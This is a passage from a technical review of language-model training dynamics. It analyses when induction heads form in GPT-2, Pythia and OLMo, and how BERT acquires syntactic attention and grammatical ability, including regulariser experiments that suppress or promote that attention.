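where B is the number of sequences per batch and C is the context length in tokens. Multiplying by B × C, the tokens in each update, gives the number of tokens at onset:

N = e<sup>13.26</sup> B<sup>0.63</sup> C<sup>0.38</sup>.

Doubling the batch therefore cuts the number of updates by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%. Doubling the context cuts the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%.

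No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, and above that length the rise was steeper for longer contexts. Aoyama and colleagues suspected that this was because longer text contains more repeated pairs of tokens. To check, they held batch and context fixed and selected training text with more or fewer repetitions. Repetition clearly changed the slope of the rise (a rank correlation of 0.93) but had no significant effect on its onset. However, the correlation with onset was −0.64 and the experiment had only a handful of settings, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

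#### How well the formula fits

The headline correlation of .986 between the predicted and observed number of tokens at onset overstates how well the formula works. Both quantities contain the factor B × C, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million across the models, so they would correlate strongly even if the formula predicted the number of updates poorly. A fairer test is to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit. On this test, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance, depending on which models Aoyama and colleagues left out.

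They also repeated six configurations with three seeds each. The table compares the average onset in those runs with what the formula gives.

| Batch × context | Observed onset (updates) | Formula (updates) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 |
| 16 × 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 |
| 16 × 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 |
| 16 × 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 |
| 128 × 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 |
| 512 × 1,024 | 810 | 780 |

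The formula is right to within a factor of 1.6 in every case, which is impressive given that it uses only two numbers known before training. Its errors are still larger than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 2% to 16%, so some of the error is systematic. The onset moves much less at large batch sizes than the formula predicts. Going from 128 to 512 sequences should cut the number of updates by 40%, but the observed drop is 16%. Aoyama and colleagues also noticed this flattening. They suspect that beyond a certain batch size, larger batches hardly improve each update, so the onset eventually stops getting earlier.

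Model size had no significant effect on the onset, with an estimated exponent of −0.003. This agrees with Olsson and colleagues' observation that models of very different sizes go through the transition at about the same time. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so a hundredfold difference in size could still move the onset by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction.

The formula also omits the learning rate, because all the GPT-2 models in the fit had the same peak learning rate and the same proportion of warm-up. It is best seen as a good summary of one training recipe and the Pythia models.

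### Dating the heads in Pythia

With Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 391 updates, or 0.82 billion tokens, which falls between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. (Aoyama and Wilcox give Pythia's batch size as 2,048, apparently confusing it with the sequence length. With that value the formula would give 302 updates and 1.27 billion tokens. The later paper with Schneider uses the correct figure.)

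The formula was fitted partly to Pythia, so 391 should not be treated as a successful prediction. Six of the 35 models used in the fit are Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They all have the same batch size and context length, and each of their updates contains four times as many tokens as the largest update in the GPT-2 runs. They therefore strongly influence the formula at the batch size and context length where one would want to test it. Leaving some models out of the fit doesn't solve the problem, because a few Pythia models will almost always remain in it.

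The runs with three seeds partly avoid this problem. Aoyama and colleagues refitted the formula to those six configurations alone, none of which is a Pythia model, and got a batch exponent of −0.47 instead of −0.37. The new coefficients give about 327 updates for Pythia, which is in the same gap between checkpoints. But this estimate extrapolates to larger updates, and the flattening at large batch sizes suggests that it may be too early. Applying the smaller changes seen between neighbouring configurations to the observed 810 updates at 512 × 1,024 gives about 660 updates for Pythia, which is in the next gap. The formula alone can't determine which gap is right.

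#### Why a threshold gives 2 billion tokens

Aoyama and Wilcox date the transition in Pythia to 2 billion tokens, about two and a half times the formula's figure. Their date corresponds to step 1,000, and the previous checkpoint is step 512, so the score crossed their threshold somewhere between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens. This is compatible with a rise that began at 0.82 billion, because the score takes time to reach the threshold after it starts rising.

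The threshold also comes later than the estimated onset in their own small models. A two-layer GPT-2 model trained on batches of four sequences crossed the threshold between 32 and 64 million tokens. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives an onset of 19 million, so the threshold came at 1.7 to 3.3 times the estimated onset. Both dates are roughly 30 to 45 times earlier than the corresponding ones for Pythia.

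Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B locate the rise more directly. The head with the highest induction selectivity at the end of training had a selectivity of 0.2 at step 256, 3.9 at step 512 and 172 at step 3,000. Xu dates the circuit in this model to about 6 billion tokens, or step 3,000, because his main series has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 3,000. In a separate check of the noise in his measure, he found that the strongest head at step 1,000 had a selectivity of 125. Chance doesn't explain this value, since the highest ratio was 7.3 when he measured attention to randomly chosen positions in 500 draws at the same step. At least one head had therefore passed his threshold of 50 by 2.1 billion tokens.

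These results suggest that the rise has barely begun by step 512 and mostly happens between steps 512 and 1,000. A slight increase between steps 256 and 512 fits the formula's estimate, though the rise probably starts closer to step 512 than to the middle of that interval. A test of a detector on Pythia should therefore accept step 512 if the detector is meant to find the beginning of the change, or step 1,000 if it is meant to find the steepest part.

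In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the geometry of Pythia-1.4B's internal representations changes abruptly between steps 256 and 512. They compare this change with the formation of induction heads but did not measure the heads. Because much else changes during those steps, which cover half a billion tokens, the similar timing is weak evidence that the two events are connected.

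#### Structure and behaviour in the same gap

The spacing of the checkpoints also limits what one can learn about cause. Aoyama and Wilcox found that the Pythia models' in-context learning score rises most between 1 and 2 billion tokens, and that the prefix-matching score crosses their threshold in the same interval. One therefore can't tell from these checkpoints whether the induction heads or the improvement came first.

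With more closely spaced checkpoints, the changes do appear in a consistent order. In their GPT-2 runs, Aoyama and colleagues measured how often the model correctly predicted the next token in a repeated random sequence. This accuracy always jumped shortly after the attention scores did. The delay is expected if the heads cause the improvement, but part of it comes from using accuracy as the measure. Accuracy stays at zero while the correct token rises from last to second among the model's predictions, and changes only when the token reaches first. The average rank of the correct token, which reflects the entire improvement in rank, changed at about the same time as the attention scores in the run they show in detail.

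### The disagreement over OLMo 1B

For OLMo 1B, the published dates seem impossible to reconcile. Each update contains about 2.1 million tokens, about as many as in Pythia, so the formula gives a similar onset. It again gives 391 updates if the sequences are 2,048 tokens long, 465 if they are 1,024, and 329 if they are 4,096. These onsets all fall between 0.7 and 1.0 billion tokens. Even if the formula is wrong by the largest factor in the table above, the rise should have started before the first public checkpoint, at 2.1 billion tokens. But Xu, in a single-author preprint, dates the induction circuit in the same model to 23 billion tokens.

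Most of the conflict disappears because the 23 billion figure marks the first checkpoint in Xu's sample at which three heads pass his screen. The previous checkpoint in the sample is at 10 billion tokens, so the third head passed somewhere between the two. Xu also reports that, of the three heads in the final circuit, one had passed by 2 billion tokens, the first public checkpoint, and two had passed by 10 billion. If that is right, OLMo 1B already had an induction head at the first public checkpoint, as the formula implies.

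Xu uses the date to compare when induction heads form with when attention sinks form. Attention sinks are heads that put most of their attention on the first token regardless of content, and they make up at least half of OLMo 1B's heads only by 264 billion tokens. His conclusion that the sinks came much later holds whether the induction heads formed at 2 billion tokens or at 23 billion. The imprecision matters only when others use the date as the onset of the transition.

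However, some of Xu's detailed figures conflict, so they call for caution. He reports that the last of the three final heads in OLMo 1B passes the threshold only at the end of training, and that no head drops out of the circuit. At most two heads could therefore have passed by 23 billion tokens, but that date requires three. He also writes that the induction function appears in OLMo 1B at about 10 billion tokens, although one head had supposedly passed at 2 billion. Similarly, he reports that one head of Pythia's final circuit passes at 0.5 billion tokens, but dates the first appearance of the function to about 6 billion. A head hovering near the threshold, or a ratio inflated by a tiny baseline, could produce such inconsistencies, so the head at 2 billion tokens may be a false positive.

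#### If the heads really did form late

If the head at 2 billion tokens is spurious, OLMo 1B formed its induction heads after several times as many tokens as Pythia 1B, even though the two models are similar in size and process the same number of tokens per step. Several things could explain this difference.

The training text could matter, since Pythia learned from the Pile and OLMo from DCLM, according to Xu. Using artificial data, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads need repeated pairs of tokens that are both frequent and reliable. When 10% of tokens were repeats of an earlier token, heads formed if the repeat was followed by the same token as before at least 30% of the time, but not if this happened only 10% or 20% of the time. Ordinary text in contexts of a thousand tokens or more contains a great deal of repetition, so a large web collection is unlikely to prevent the heads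 from forming. It could make them form more slowly, which would delay a date based on a threshold much more than one based on the first knot.

The training procedure may also explain the discrepancy. The formula has no term for learning rate, warm-up length or architectural details, and OLMo was not among the models used to fit it. An unusually long warm-up could delay the onset without contradicting Aoyama and colleagues' measurements. There is also only one run of OLMo 1B, but the GPT-2 experiments varied little between seeds, so a tenfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

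Numerical precision may also play a part. Xu ran the OLMo checkpoints at half precision (16-bit) but had to use full precision for Pythia, because attention values in its earliest checkpoints were too small for the 16-bit format and made the ratios meaningless. OLMo is well past random initialisation by step 1,000, so precision is probably not the main reason, but it is easy to check.

#### A measurement that would decide

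The most useful next step would be to compute the prefix-matching score of all 256 heads in OLMo 1B at each public checkpoint from step 1,000 to step 11,000. Running the same code at full precision on Pythia 1B at steps 512 and 1,000 could provide a comparison. Adding the in-context learning score would show whether behaviour changes along with attention, and none of these measurements requires training.

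If a head in OLMo 1B already has a high score at step 1,000, the heads began to form before 2.1 billion tokens, and Xu's later dates describe the growth of the circuit. If every head is still near chance at step 1,000 and the scores rise sharply at a later checkpoint, the formula fails for OLMo. A low but increasing score at step 1,000 would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either an early onset with slow growth or a late onset that had just begun. The slope over the next few checkpoints should help distinguish the two.

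Even a high score at step 1,000 would show only that induction heads formed sometime in the first 1,000 steps, which is not precise enough to confirm the formula's estimate of 0.7 to 1.0 billion tokens. To confirm it, someone would have to repeat those steps with the original settings and save checkpoints along the way. They make up less than 0.1% of OLMo 1B's training.

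## How BERT acquires syntactic attention, and when

Public checkpoints cover BERT's early training even less well than OLMo's, so the best estimates of when syntactic attention structure (SAS) forms come from Chen and colleagues, who trained BERT-Base from scratch with three seeds. They found that attention heads came to specialise in grammatical relations during a steep drop in the loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and that the model's judgements of grammar improved soon afterwards.

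### Reading a parse from attention

Linguists often describe a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on, called its parent. In "My uncle repaired the old clock", "old" describes "clock", so its parent is "clock". The clock is the thing repaired, so the parent of "clock" is "repaired".

| Word | Parent | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| My | uncle | possessive |
| uncle | repaired | subject |
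| repaired | none | main verb |
| the | clock | determiner |
| old | clock | adjective |
| clock | repaired | object |

Chen and colleagues test whether BERT's attention follows these links by comparing it with 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts that linguists have parsed. BERT often splits a word into several tokens, so they first convert attention between tokens into attention between words. They sum the attention to a word's tokens and average the attention from them.

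Each head then proposes a parent for every word. For word *i*, the proposal is

parent(*i*) = the word *j* that maximises max(α<sub>ij</sub>, α<sub>ji</sub>),

where α<sub>ij</sub> is the attention that *i* gives to *j* in that head. The direction of the link doesn't matter. Suppose that in one head "clock" gives 0.30 of its attention to "old" and 0.10 to "repaired", while "repaired" gives 0.55 to "clock". If no other link with "clock" is stronger, the head proposes "repaired", which is correct.

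No single head does this well for every relation, so Chen and colleagues find the most accurate head for each one, such as objects or determiners. The unlabeled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words for which the best head for the relevant relation finds the correct parent. If those heads found every parent in the example except that of "clock", the score would be four out of five, or 80%.

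The name "unlabeled attachment score" (UAS) is slightly misleading. The score ignores the type of link, but the procedure uses the treebank's label to choose which head to consult. A high UAS therefore shows that some head tracks objects and another tracks determiners, but not that BERT could parse a new sentence without those labels.

A head can also get some relations right just by attending to neighbouring words, because English words are often next to their parents. In the example, this is true of three of the five words that have a parent. The formulas also use the same documents to choose the best heads and to score them. This hardly matters for a relation with thousands of examples, but for a rare one, the best of 144 heads may score well partly by luck. Both effects make the absolute level of UAS hard to interpret. A sudden rise in UAS is more informative, although it could also happen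 if heads suddenly began attending to neighbouring words.

### Scoring grammatical judgement

The BLiMP benchmark tests grammatical ability without measuring attention. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and only one sentence in each pair is acceptable. One pair contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with the same sentence ending in "himself".

BERT fills in blanks and doesn't directly give a probability for a whole sentence. Chen and colleagues therefore mask each token in turn and add up the log probabilities of the correct tokens:

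PLL(*x*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> log P(*x*<sub>i</sub> | all the other tokens of *x*).

BERT gets the pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher pseudo-log-likelihood. In the paper's example, the acceptable sentence, with "themselves", averages −0.8 and the unacceptable one, with "himself", averages −6.0, so BERT gets this pair right. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

### Two onsets within one drop in the loss

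Chen and colleagues trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books, with a learning rate that grew for the first 10,000 steps and then declined. They planned for a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000, because longer runs often became numerically unstable, and restarting an unstable run can itself produce a jump.

In all three seeds, the loss falls steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. UAS rises sharply at the start of this drop, at a point Chen and colleagues call the structure onset. Almost all of the rise happens within a brief window, and UAS then levels off, more steadily in some seeds than in others. The loss keeps falling steeply, and during this second part of the drop BLiMP accuracy begins to climb, at a point they call the capabilities onset. BLiMP accuracy averages 74% at step 100,000 and 75% at step 300,000, so later training adds very little on this test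 even though the loss falls from 1.77 to 1.55.

Such a visible drop in the average loss suggests that many tokens were affected, and other measurements fit this. Chen and colleagues took short fragments from documents, masked one token in each, and found that BERT became much better at predicting it around the structure onset, whatever the fragment's length. They also fine-tuned checkpoints on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Scores on most of these tasks jumped at the structure onset too, together with the attention pattern and before BLiMP scores improved. The complexity of the model's representations, measured as intrinsic dimension, rose between the two onsets.

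BLiMP accuracy is an average over different kinds of grammar, so dating "grammatical ability" to a single point in training hides differences between them. Most categories clearly improve at the capabilities onset, but accuracy in some of them falls at the structure onset.

The events occur in the same order in three seeds, which is decent evidence that the structure appears first. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they saved checkpoints less often by this stage, and that the improvements on fragments of different lengths may look simultaneous only for that reason. The infrequent checkpoints also limit how precisely the interval between the two onsets can be measured. Both onsets fall within a drop of about 10,000 steps, so their order depends on a small number of checkpoints in each run.

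### What the maximum-acceleration rule returns

Chen and colleagues date both onsets with a rule that picks the step where the change over the next Δ steps most exceeds the change over the previous Δ steps. For a curve that is flat and then rises, this is roughly where the rise begins. A falling loss needs the opposite sign, because otherwise the rule picks the end of the drop.

The result depends on Δ, as an invented series shows. The last two columns give the quantity that the rule maximises.

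| Step | UAS | Δ = 5,000 | Δ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | | |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.01 | |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 15,000 | 0.23 | 0.05 | **0.19** |
| 20,000 | 0.30 | **0.08** | 0.16 |
| 25,000 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| 30,000 | 0.55 | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| 35,000 | 0.56 | −0.01 | |
| 40,000 | 0.56 | | |

With Δ = 5,000, the onset is at step 20,000, where the gain in UAS per 5,000 steps increases from 0.07 to 0.15. With Δ = 10,000, the onset moves to step 15,000 because the longer window already includes much of the later rise.

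The measured onset also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. If the same run were checkpointed only every 10,000 steps, the rule with Δ = 10,000 would give 0.08 at step 10,000 and 0.16 at step 20,000, so the onset would again be at 20,000. Interpolating the missing values, as Chen and colleagues do where they need to, doesn't recover the earlier onset, because the interpolated curve gives only 0.12 at step 15,000.

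These shifts of 5,000 steps are half the length of the drop in which Chen and colleagues place both onsets. The two dates are comparable only if one uses the same Δ for UAS and BLiMP, and ideally checks that their order stays the same at other values of Δ. Even then, a curve that starts slowly may get a different date from one that starts abruptly at the same step.

### Checks on the abruptness

UAS and BLiMP both count right and wrong answers, which can make gradual progress look sudden. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced each with a continuous measure. For the structure, they used the amount of attention on a word's grammatical neighbours, whether or not it was the largest amount. For the ability, they used the relative probability of the acceptable sentence,

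*p* / (*p* + *p̄*),

where *p* belongs to the acceptable sentence and *p̄* to the other one. Both jumps remained clear.

The check is more convincing for attention than for grammar. The relative probability is continuous, but it still changes fastest when the two sentences are about equally likely. If the difference between their log probabilities rises steadily from −3 to 3, the relative probability goes from 5% to 95%, with most of the change in the middle. Plotting that difference directly would be a stricter test.

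The jumps could also be an artefact of plotting against training steps. If the optimiser made unusually large changes to the weights between steps 20,000 and 30,000, gradual learning would look abrupt. The learning-rate schedule is unlikely to have caused such changes, because the warm-up ended at step 10,000 and the rate then declined smoothly. To check for other causes, Chen and colleagues replotted the curves against the overall size of the weights (their norm), their distance from the initial weights, and the length of the path they had travelled. The jumps appeared on every axis. The path length is approximate because it sums straight-line distances between saved checkpoints and leaves out any detours between them.

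These checks make it hard to dismiss the transition as an artefact of plotting, but they don't show that BERT has to learn this way. Chen and colleagues mention that abrupt changes can result from poor training settings and might disappear with a different architecture or optimiser.

### From steps to tokens

At 131,072 tokens per step, steps 20,000 to 30,000 correspond to 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. The paper by Chen and colleagues mistakenly equates 100,000 steps with about 13 million tokens and 300,000 steps with about 39 million. Both figures should be in billions, because 13 million tokens over 100,000 steps would be only 130 tokens per step, less than one per sequence.

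Even the corrected figures assume full sequences, which BERT training does not always use. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), who later reproduced BERT training in *Subspace Chronicles*, used batches of 256 sentence pairs with the same maximum length of 512 tokens, but their pairs averaged only about 52 tokens. They counted 133 million tokens in 10,000 steps, a tenth of what the maximum length implies. If the sequences used by Chen and colleagues were equally short, the loss would drop at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues describe a fixed sequence length of 512, which suggests that their sequences were longer, but dating the drop in steps avoids the question.

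### What the MultiBERTs can date

The MultiBERTs are the natural choice for repeating these measurements. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 BERT-Base models with different initial weights and different orders of the training data. Each model trained for two million steps with a batch of 256 sequences. For each of five runs, they also released the initial weights and 28 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and one every 100,000 steps after that.

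Chen and colleagues computed the loss, UAS and BLiMP accuracy for the five runs. UAS has already plateaued by step 20,000, the first checkpoint after initialisation. BLiMP accuracy also appears to have stopped rising by then, and the loss falls much more slowly afterwards.

Both onsets therefore fall between step 0 and step 20,000, so these checkpoints can't show which came first. They also can't show that either change was abrupt, because a steady rise over all 20,000 steps would leave the same values. The checkpoints would have the same limits if the MultiBERTs had followed the schedule of the three retrained models, because both onsets would then fall between steps 20,000 and 40,000. Chen and colleagues conclude only that the MultiBERTs are compatible with the same transition, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

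The maximum-acceleration rule would do badly on these runs. Suppose UAS is 0.20 at step 0, 0.55 at step 20,000, and 0.56 at steps 40,000 and 60,000. With Δ = 20,000, the rule gives −0.34 at step 20,000 and −0.01 at step 40,000. It would choose step 40,000 because that value is larger, although almost all of the rise happened by step 20,000.

The step at which BERT models acquire syntactic attention structure varies between sets of runs. At step 20,000, the models of Chen and colleagues were only entering the steep drop, while the MultiBERTs had already acquired the structure. Both sets of models used nearly the same training recipe, and the MultiBERTs ended up with slightly lower loss and slightly higher BLiMP accuracy. The range of 20,000 to 30,000 steps that Chen and colleagues observed therefore can't be generalized to BERT-Base.

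#### Filling the first 20,000 steps

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues faced the same gap, so they retrained the beginning of all five runs from the original initial weights. They saved 29 checkpoints, every 100 steps up to step 1,000 and then every 1,000. The exact training text was not public, so they assembled a similar collection. Their results still fit well with those from the official checkpoints from step 20,000 onwards.

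Researchers trained linear classifiers, or probes, to recover linguistic information from the vector that BERT computes for each token. They did not measure UAS or BLiMP. One probe predicted the relation between a word and its syntactic parent, such as subject or object. Its accuracy rose most between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then rose slowly until about step 100,000. The probe for parts of speech improved in the same period but was close to its final accuracy by step 10,000. Results differed little between random seeds.

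This probe is less demanding than UAS. It can succeed by recognising that "clock" is an object without finding its verb, and it can use information from any layer, whether or not a head attends from one word to the other. Its rise suggests that the MultiBERTs were learning a lot of syntax before step 10,000, but it doesn't show when the attention structure formed. Chen and colleagues could rule out the warm-up as a direct cause in their own runs, but the same argument doesn't work for the MultiBERTs because the learning rate was still rising throughout the steep period.

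Measuring UAS and BLiMP accuracy at these early checkpoints would be the most useful next step. It would need no new training and could place each onset within about 1,000 steps in five seeds. If UAS still rose before BLiMP accuracy, that would be a much stronger replication than the official MultiBERTs can provide.

*Attention Head Specialization* (2026) reports finer measurements on a smaller model, BERT-Small, trained for 15,000 steps with a checkpoint every 500. UAS again rises abruptly during training, but only if the dataset is large enough. The paper also reports UAS separately for the four most common relations in the *Wall Street Journal* text. These link determiners to nouns, subjects to verbs, prepositions to the nouns they introduce, and nouns to other nouns in compounds such as "stock market". All four need about the same minimum amount of data, and the paper interprets this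 as a sign that the model acquires them together. However, this is evidence about how much text the relations require, and two relations with the same minimum could still form at different steps within a run.

### Syntactic attention in GPT-2 and Pythia

Aoyama and Wilcox looked for the same structure in autoregressive models, where a word can attend only to earlier words. Any two words then have only one possible attention link, from the later to the earlier, and Aoyama and Wilcox adapted UAS to use it. Words early in a text divide their attention among far fewer candidates. With a context of 1,024 positions, the tenth word gives each candidate 10% on average, while later words give each about 0.2%. Rescaling the weights to correct for this made little difference, so they report the unscaled scores.

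In a two-layer GPT-2 model trained with batches of four sequences, UAS rises abruptly between 16 and 64 million tokens. In Pythia, UAS is first above the threshold at step 256, or around 512 million tokens. The previous public checkpoint is step 128, so the crossing lies between the two.

| Model | Tokens per step | Steps | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, three retrained seeds | 131,072 | 20,000–30,000 | 2.6–3.9 |
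| BERT-Base, MultiBERTs | up to 131,072 | 0–20,000 | 0–2.6 |
| GPT-2, two layers | 4,096 | 3,900–15,600 | 0.016–0.064 |
| Pythia | 2,097,152 | 128–256 | 0.27–0.54 |

The row for the retrained seeds gives the loss drop that contains the UAS spike, and the token figures for BERT assume full sequences. As with induction heads, the timing doesn't carry over from one model to another, whether measured in steps or tokens. Pythia takes far fewer steps than the small GPT-2 model but several times as many tokens, as expected from its larger batches.

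BERT takes longer on both counts than the small GPT-2 model, at least in the retrained runs. This may be partly because BERT predicts only 15% of its tokens. Counting only those, its drop in loss comes at about 0.4 to 0.6 billion tokens, close to Pythia's figure. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, because the GPT-2 figure is still about ten times lower and the models also differ in depth and learning rate.

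Grammatical ability follows attention structure less closely in GPT-2 than in BERT. BLiMP accuracy begins to climb at about 4 million tokens, well before UAS does, so these models learn some of what BLiMP tests before the attention structure appears, perhaps from common word sequences. Accuracy pauses at around 32 to 64 million tokens, while UAS is rising, and then climbs again until about 1 billion. Aoyama and Wilcox interpret the rise in UAS as the signal for this second climb. In Pythia the order looks more like BERT's, with BLiMP accuracy rising suddenly right after UAS rises.

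Pythia also crosses the UAS threshold before the induction-head threshold, which it reaches between steps 512 and 1,000. In the two-layer GPT-2 model, the corresponding intervals overlap. However, the previous-token heads that induction heads rely on could raise UAS without specialising in grammar, because they link neighbouring words and many English words stand next to their syntactic parents. Scoring only words that are not next to their parents would show how much of the early rise is syntactic.

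## Whether syntactic attention causes grammatical ability

In the three BERT models that Chen and colleagues trained, attention heads specialised in grammatical relations shortly before the models improved on BLiMP. This order fits the idea that the specialised heads cause grammatical ability, but the order would be the same if both resulted from something else BERT was learning at the time. To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues retrained BERT with an extra term in the loss that discourages or encourages attention between grammatically linked words.

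### The syntactic regulariser

The extra term is called a syntactic regulariser. It needs to know which words are linked, so Chen and colleagues ran an automatic parser over the training text. For each word *i* and each word *j* that depends on it, they compute

γ(*i*, *j*) = max α<sub>ij</sub> + max α<sub>ji</sub>,

where α<sub>ij</sub> is the attention that *i* gives to *j*, and each maximum runs over all 144 heads. They add up γ over all the links and combine the sum with the ordinary loss on masked words:

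L = L<sub>masked</sub> + λ Σ γ(*i*, *j*).

If λ is positive, attention between linked words raises L, so training suppresses that attention; if λ is negative, it lowers L, so training promotes it. With λ = 0, the model is an ordinary BERT.

In the earlier example, "My uncle repaired the old clock", "clock" depends on "repaired". Suppose the strongest attention from "repaired" to "clock" in any head is 0.5, and the strongest in the other direction is 0.6. Then γ is 1.1, and with λ = 0.001 this link adds 0.0011 to the loss. A sequence of 512 tokens could contain 400 such links, which would add 0.44. If the masked-word loss is an average per token, as is usual, this penalty is substantial compared with a loss of about 2.

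Because γ uses the largest weight in any head, moving a link to a different head doesn't avoid the penalty. But γ ignores the type of relation, so a single head that attended to every kind of grammatical neighbour would earn the reward just as well as a set of specialized heads. UAS does measure specialization, which makes it a useful check. As intended, a positive λ kept UAS low, and a negative λ made it rise earlier.

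### Grammar with and without the structure

Chen and colleagues compared four training conditions. The table gives averages over three seeds with standard errors. The loss covers only the masked words.

| Condition | Loss, step 100,000 | GLUE, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | GLUE, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 1.55 ± 0.00 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.05 |
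| Promoted throughout | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 2.17 ± 0.04 | 0.63 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.01 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 1.76 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.00 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 1.55 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |

By step 100,000, suppression had lowered BLiMP scores by seven points. The suppressed models also showed no clear onset of either syntactic attention or grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues report the BLiMP difference as significant on a one-sided test, but it is only about twice its standard error, with three runs per condition. By step 300,000, the gap had grown to 13 points, and its uncertainty had also increased.

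The regulariser affects grammar separately from a model's general quality. In the table, the suppressed models at step 300,000 had almost the same loss and GLUE score (1.76 and 0.73) as the baseline at step 100,000 (1.77 and 0.74), but their BLiMP accuracy was 0.62, against 0.74 for the baseline. The promoted models had by far the highest loss and the lowest GLUE scores, but were as good at BLiMP as the baseline. These comparisons are better evidence that syntactic attention has a specific role in grammar than the drop in BLiMP alone, which could occur simply because the suppressed models are worse in general.

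But promoting syntactic attention did not clearly improve grammar, since the two-point advantage at step 300,000 is well within the error. In the promoted models, BLiMP accuracy began to climb after UAS did but before UAS levelled off. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention only has to reach some threshold, beyond which more of it doesn't help.

### A competing strategy and a closing window

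The loss of the suppressed models fell sharply at around step 6,000, long before the baseline's steep drop. Chen and colleagues call this point the alternative strategy onset. For a while after it, the suppressed models did better than both the baseline and the promoted models. The paper argues that BERT can learn something else early in training that is useful for prediction, and that syntactic attention normally interferes with learning it.

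To identify this strategy, they again masked one token in text fragments of various lengths. The suppressed models improved first on the longest fragments, then on progressively shorter ones. They also attended less to the nearest words, and distance predicted where they attended less accurately. Chen and colleagues conclude that these models rely more on the general content of a long stretch of text than on its local structure. They add that attention still falls on a small number of tokens, but the paper is inconsistent on this point. The suppressed models have higher entropy according to the main text, which would mean that they spread their attention more widely, but lower entropy according to a figure caption.

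If early syntactic attention crowds out something useful, a short delay might help. Chen and colleagues tested this by suppressing syntactic attention at the start of training, with λ set to 0.001, and then setting λ to 0 from a chosen step onwards. Suppression for 3,000 steps, which ends before the alternative strategy onset, made UAS rise earlier and further than in the baseline once the penalty was removed. The loss at step 100,000 was also slightly lower, at 1.75 instead of 1.77. This advantage may be partly luck, because they chose 3,000 steps from several settings for having the lowest loss at that same step. The advantage had disappeared by step 300,000, but the models' output probabilities still differed from the baseline's by more than two baseline seeds typically differ from each other.

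With longer suppression, UAS rose later and by less. When the penalty lasted beyond the alternative strategy onset, UAS never rose sharply, even after the penalty ended. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can't go through the structural transition after the alternative one.

The worst time to remove the penalty was during the alternative transition. Models released from it then had a higher final loss and lower GLUE and BLiMP scores than models released before or after. On BLiMP they came last in every category except ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can fill in. Models released late have less time to recover, so Chen and colleagues also compared each model 50,000 steps after its release and found broadly the same pattern. They suspect that changing the objective while the model is changing quickly can disrupt optimisation.

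These models are of little use for deciding whether grammar depends on syntactic attention, because they are worse at everything. The models released after the alternative transition are more informative. They never showed the sharp rise in UAS, yet Chen and colleagues describe the damage to their quality as limited. This suggests that BERT can become reasonably good without acquiring syntactic attention abruptly. It doesn't show that BERT can do without syntactic attention, which may have grown gradually in these models.

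### How much the suppressed models show

Chen and colleagues' claim that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar is too strong if taken literally, because models in which it is suppressed still score above chance on BLiMP. At step 100,000, the baseline scores 24 points above chance and the suppressed models score 17 points above. At step 300,000, the figures are 25 and 12. Models can presumably solve some BLiMP pairs from common word sequences, which would explain part of the suppressed models' remaining ability. The paper's discussion makes the more modest claim that certain abilities depend on syntactic attention and that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of them. The results support this claim, though the part about eventually finding other ways fits GLUE, where the suppressed models nearly caught up, better than BLiMP, where they fell further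 behind.

#### Grammar or proximity

A more serious problem is that the penalty may not target grammar specifically. To reduce its attention only to grammatical neighbours, a model would have to identify which words are linked, which requires the grammar it is supposedly failing to learn. It is much easier to attend less to nearby words in general, since they account for most of the penalty. The measurements of attention by distance suggest that the suppressed models did something like this.

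Poor access to nearby words would be enough to damage a model's grammar. After "the old clocks", for example, a model can predict the plural form of the next verb only if it can use the word "clocks". The alternative strategy could also have a different explanation. A model penalized for using nearby words has to learn from distant ones, so the strategy could result from the penalty rather than compete with syntactic attention in ordinary training. The benefit from 3,000 steps of suppression counts somewhat against this, but that benefit was small and temporary.

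A control experiment could settle the matter by penalising attention between grammatically unlinked words that are as far apart as the linked ones, with λ adjusted to make the penalty equally strong. If BLiMP accuracy fell just as much, the damage would come from losing local attention. The regularised runs that Chen and colleagues report all target grammatical links, so they can't rule out this explanation.

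#### No correlation across seeds

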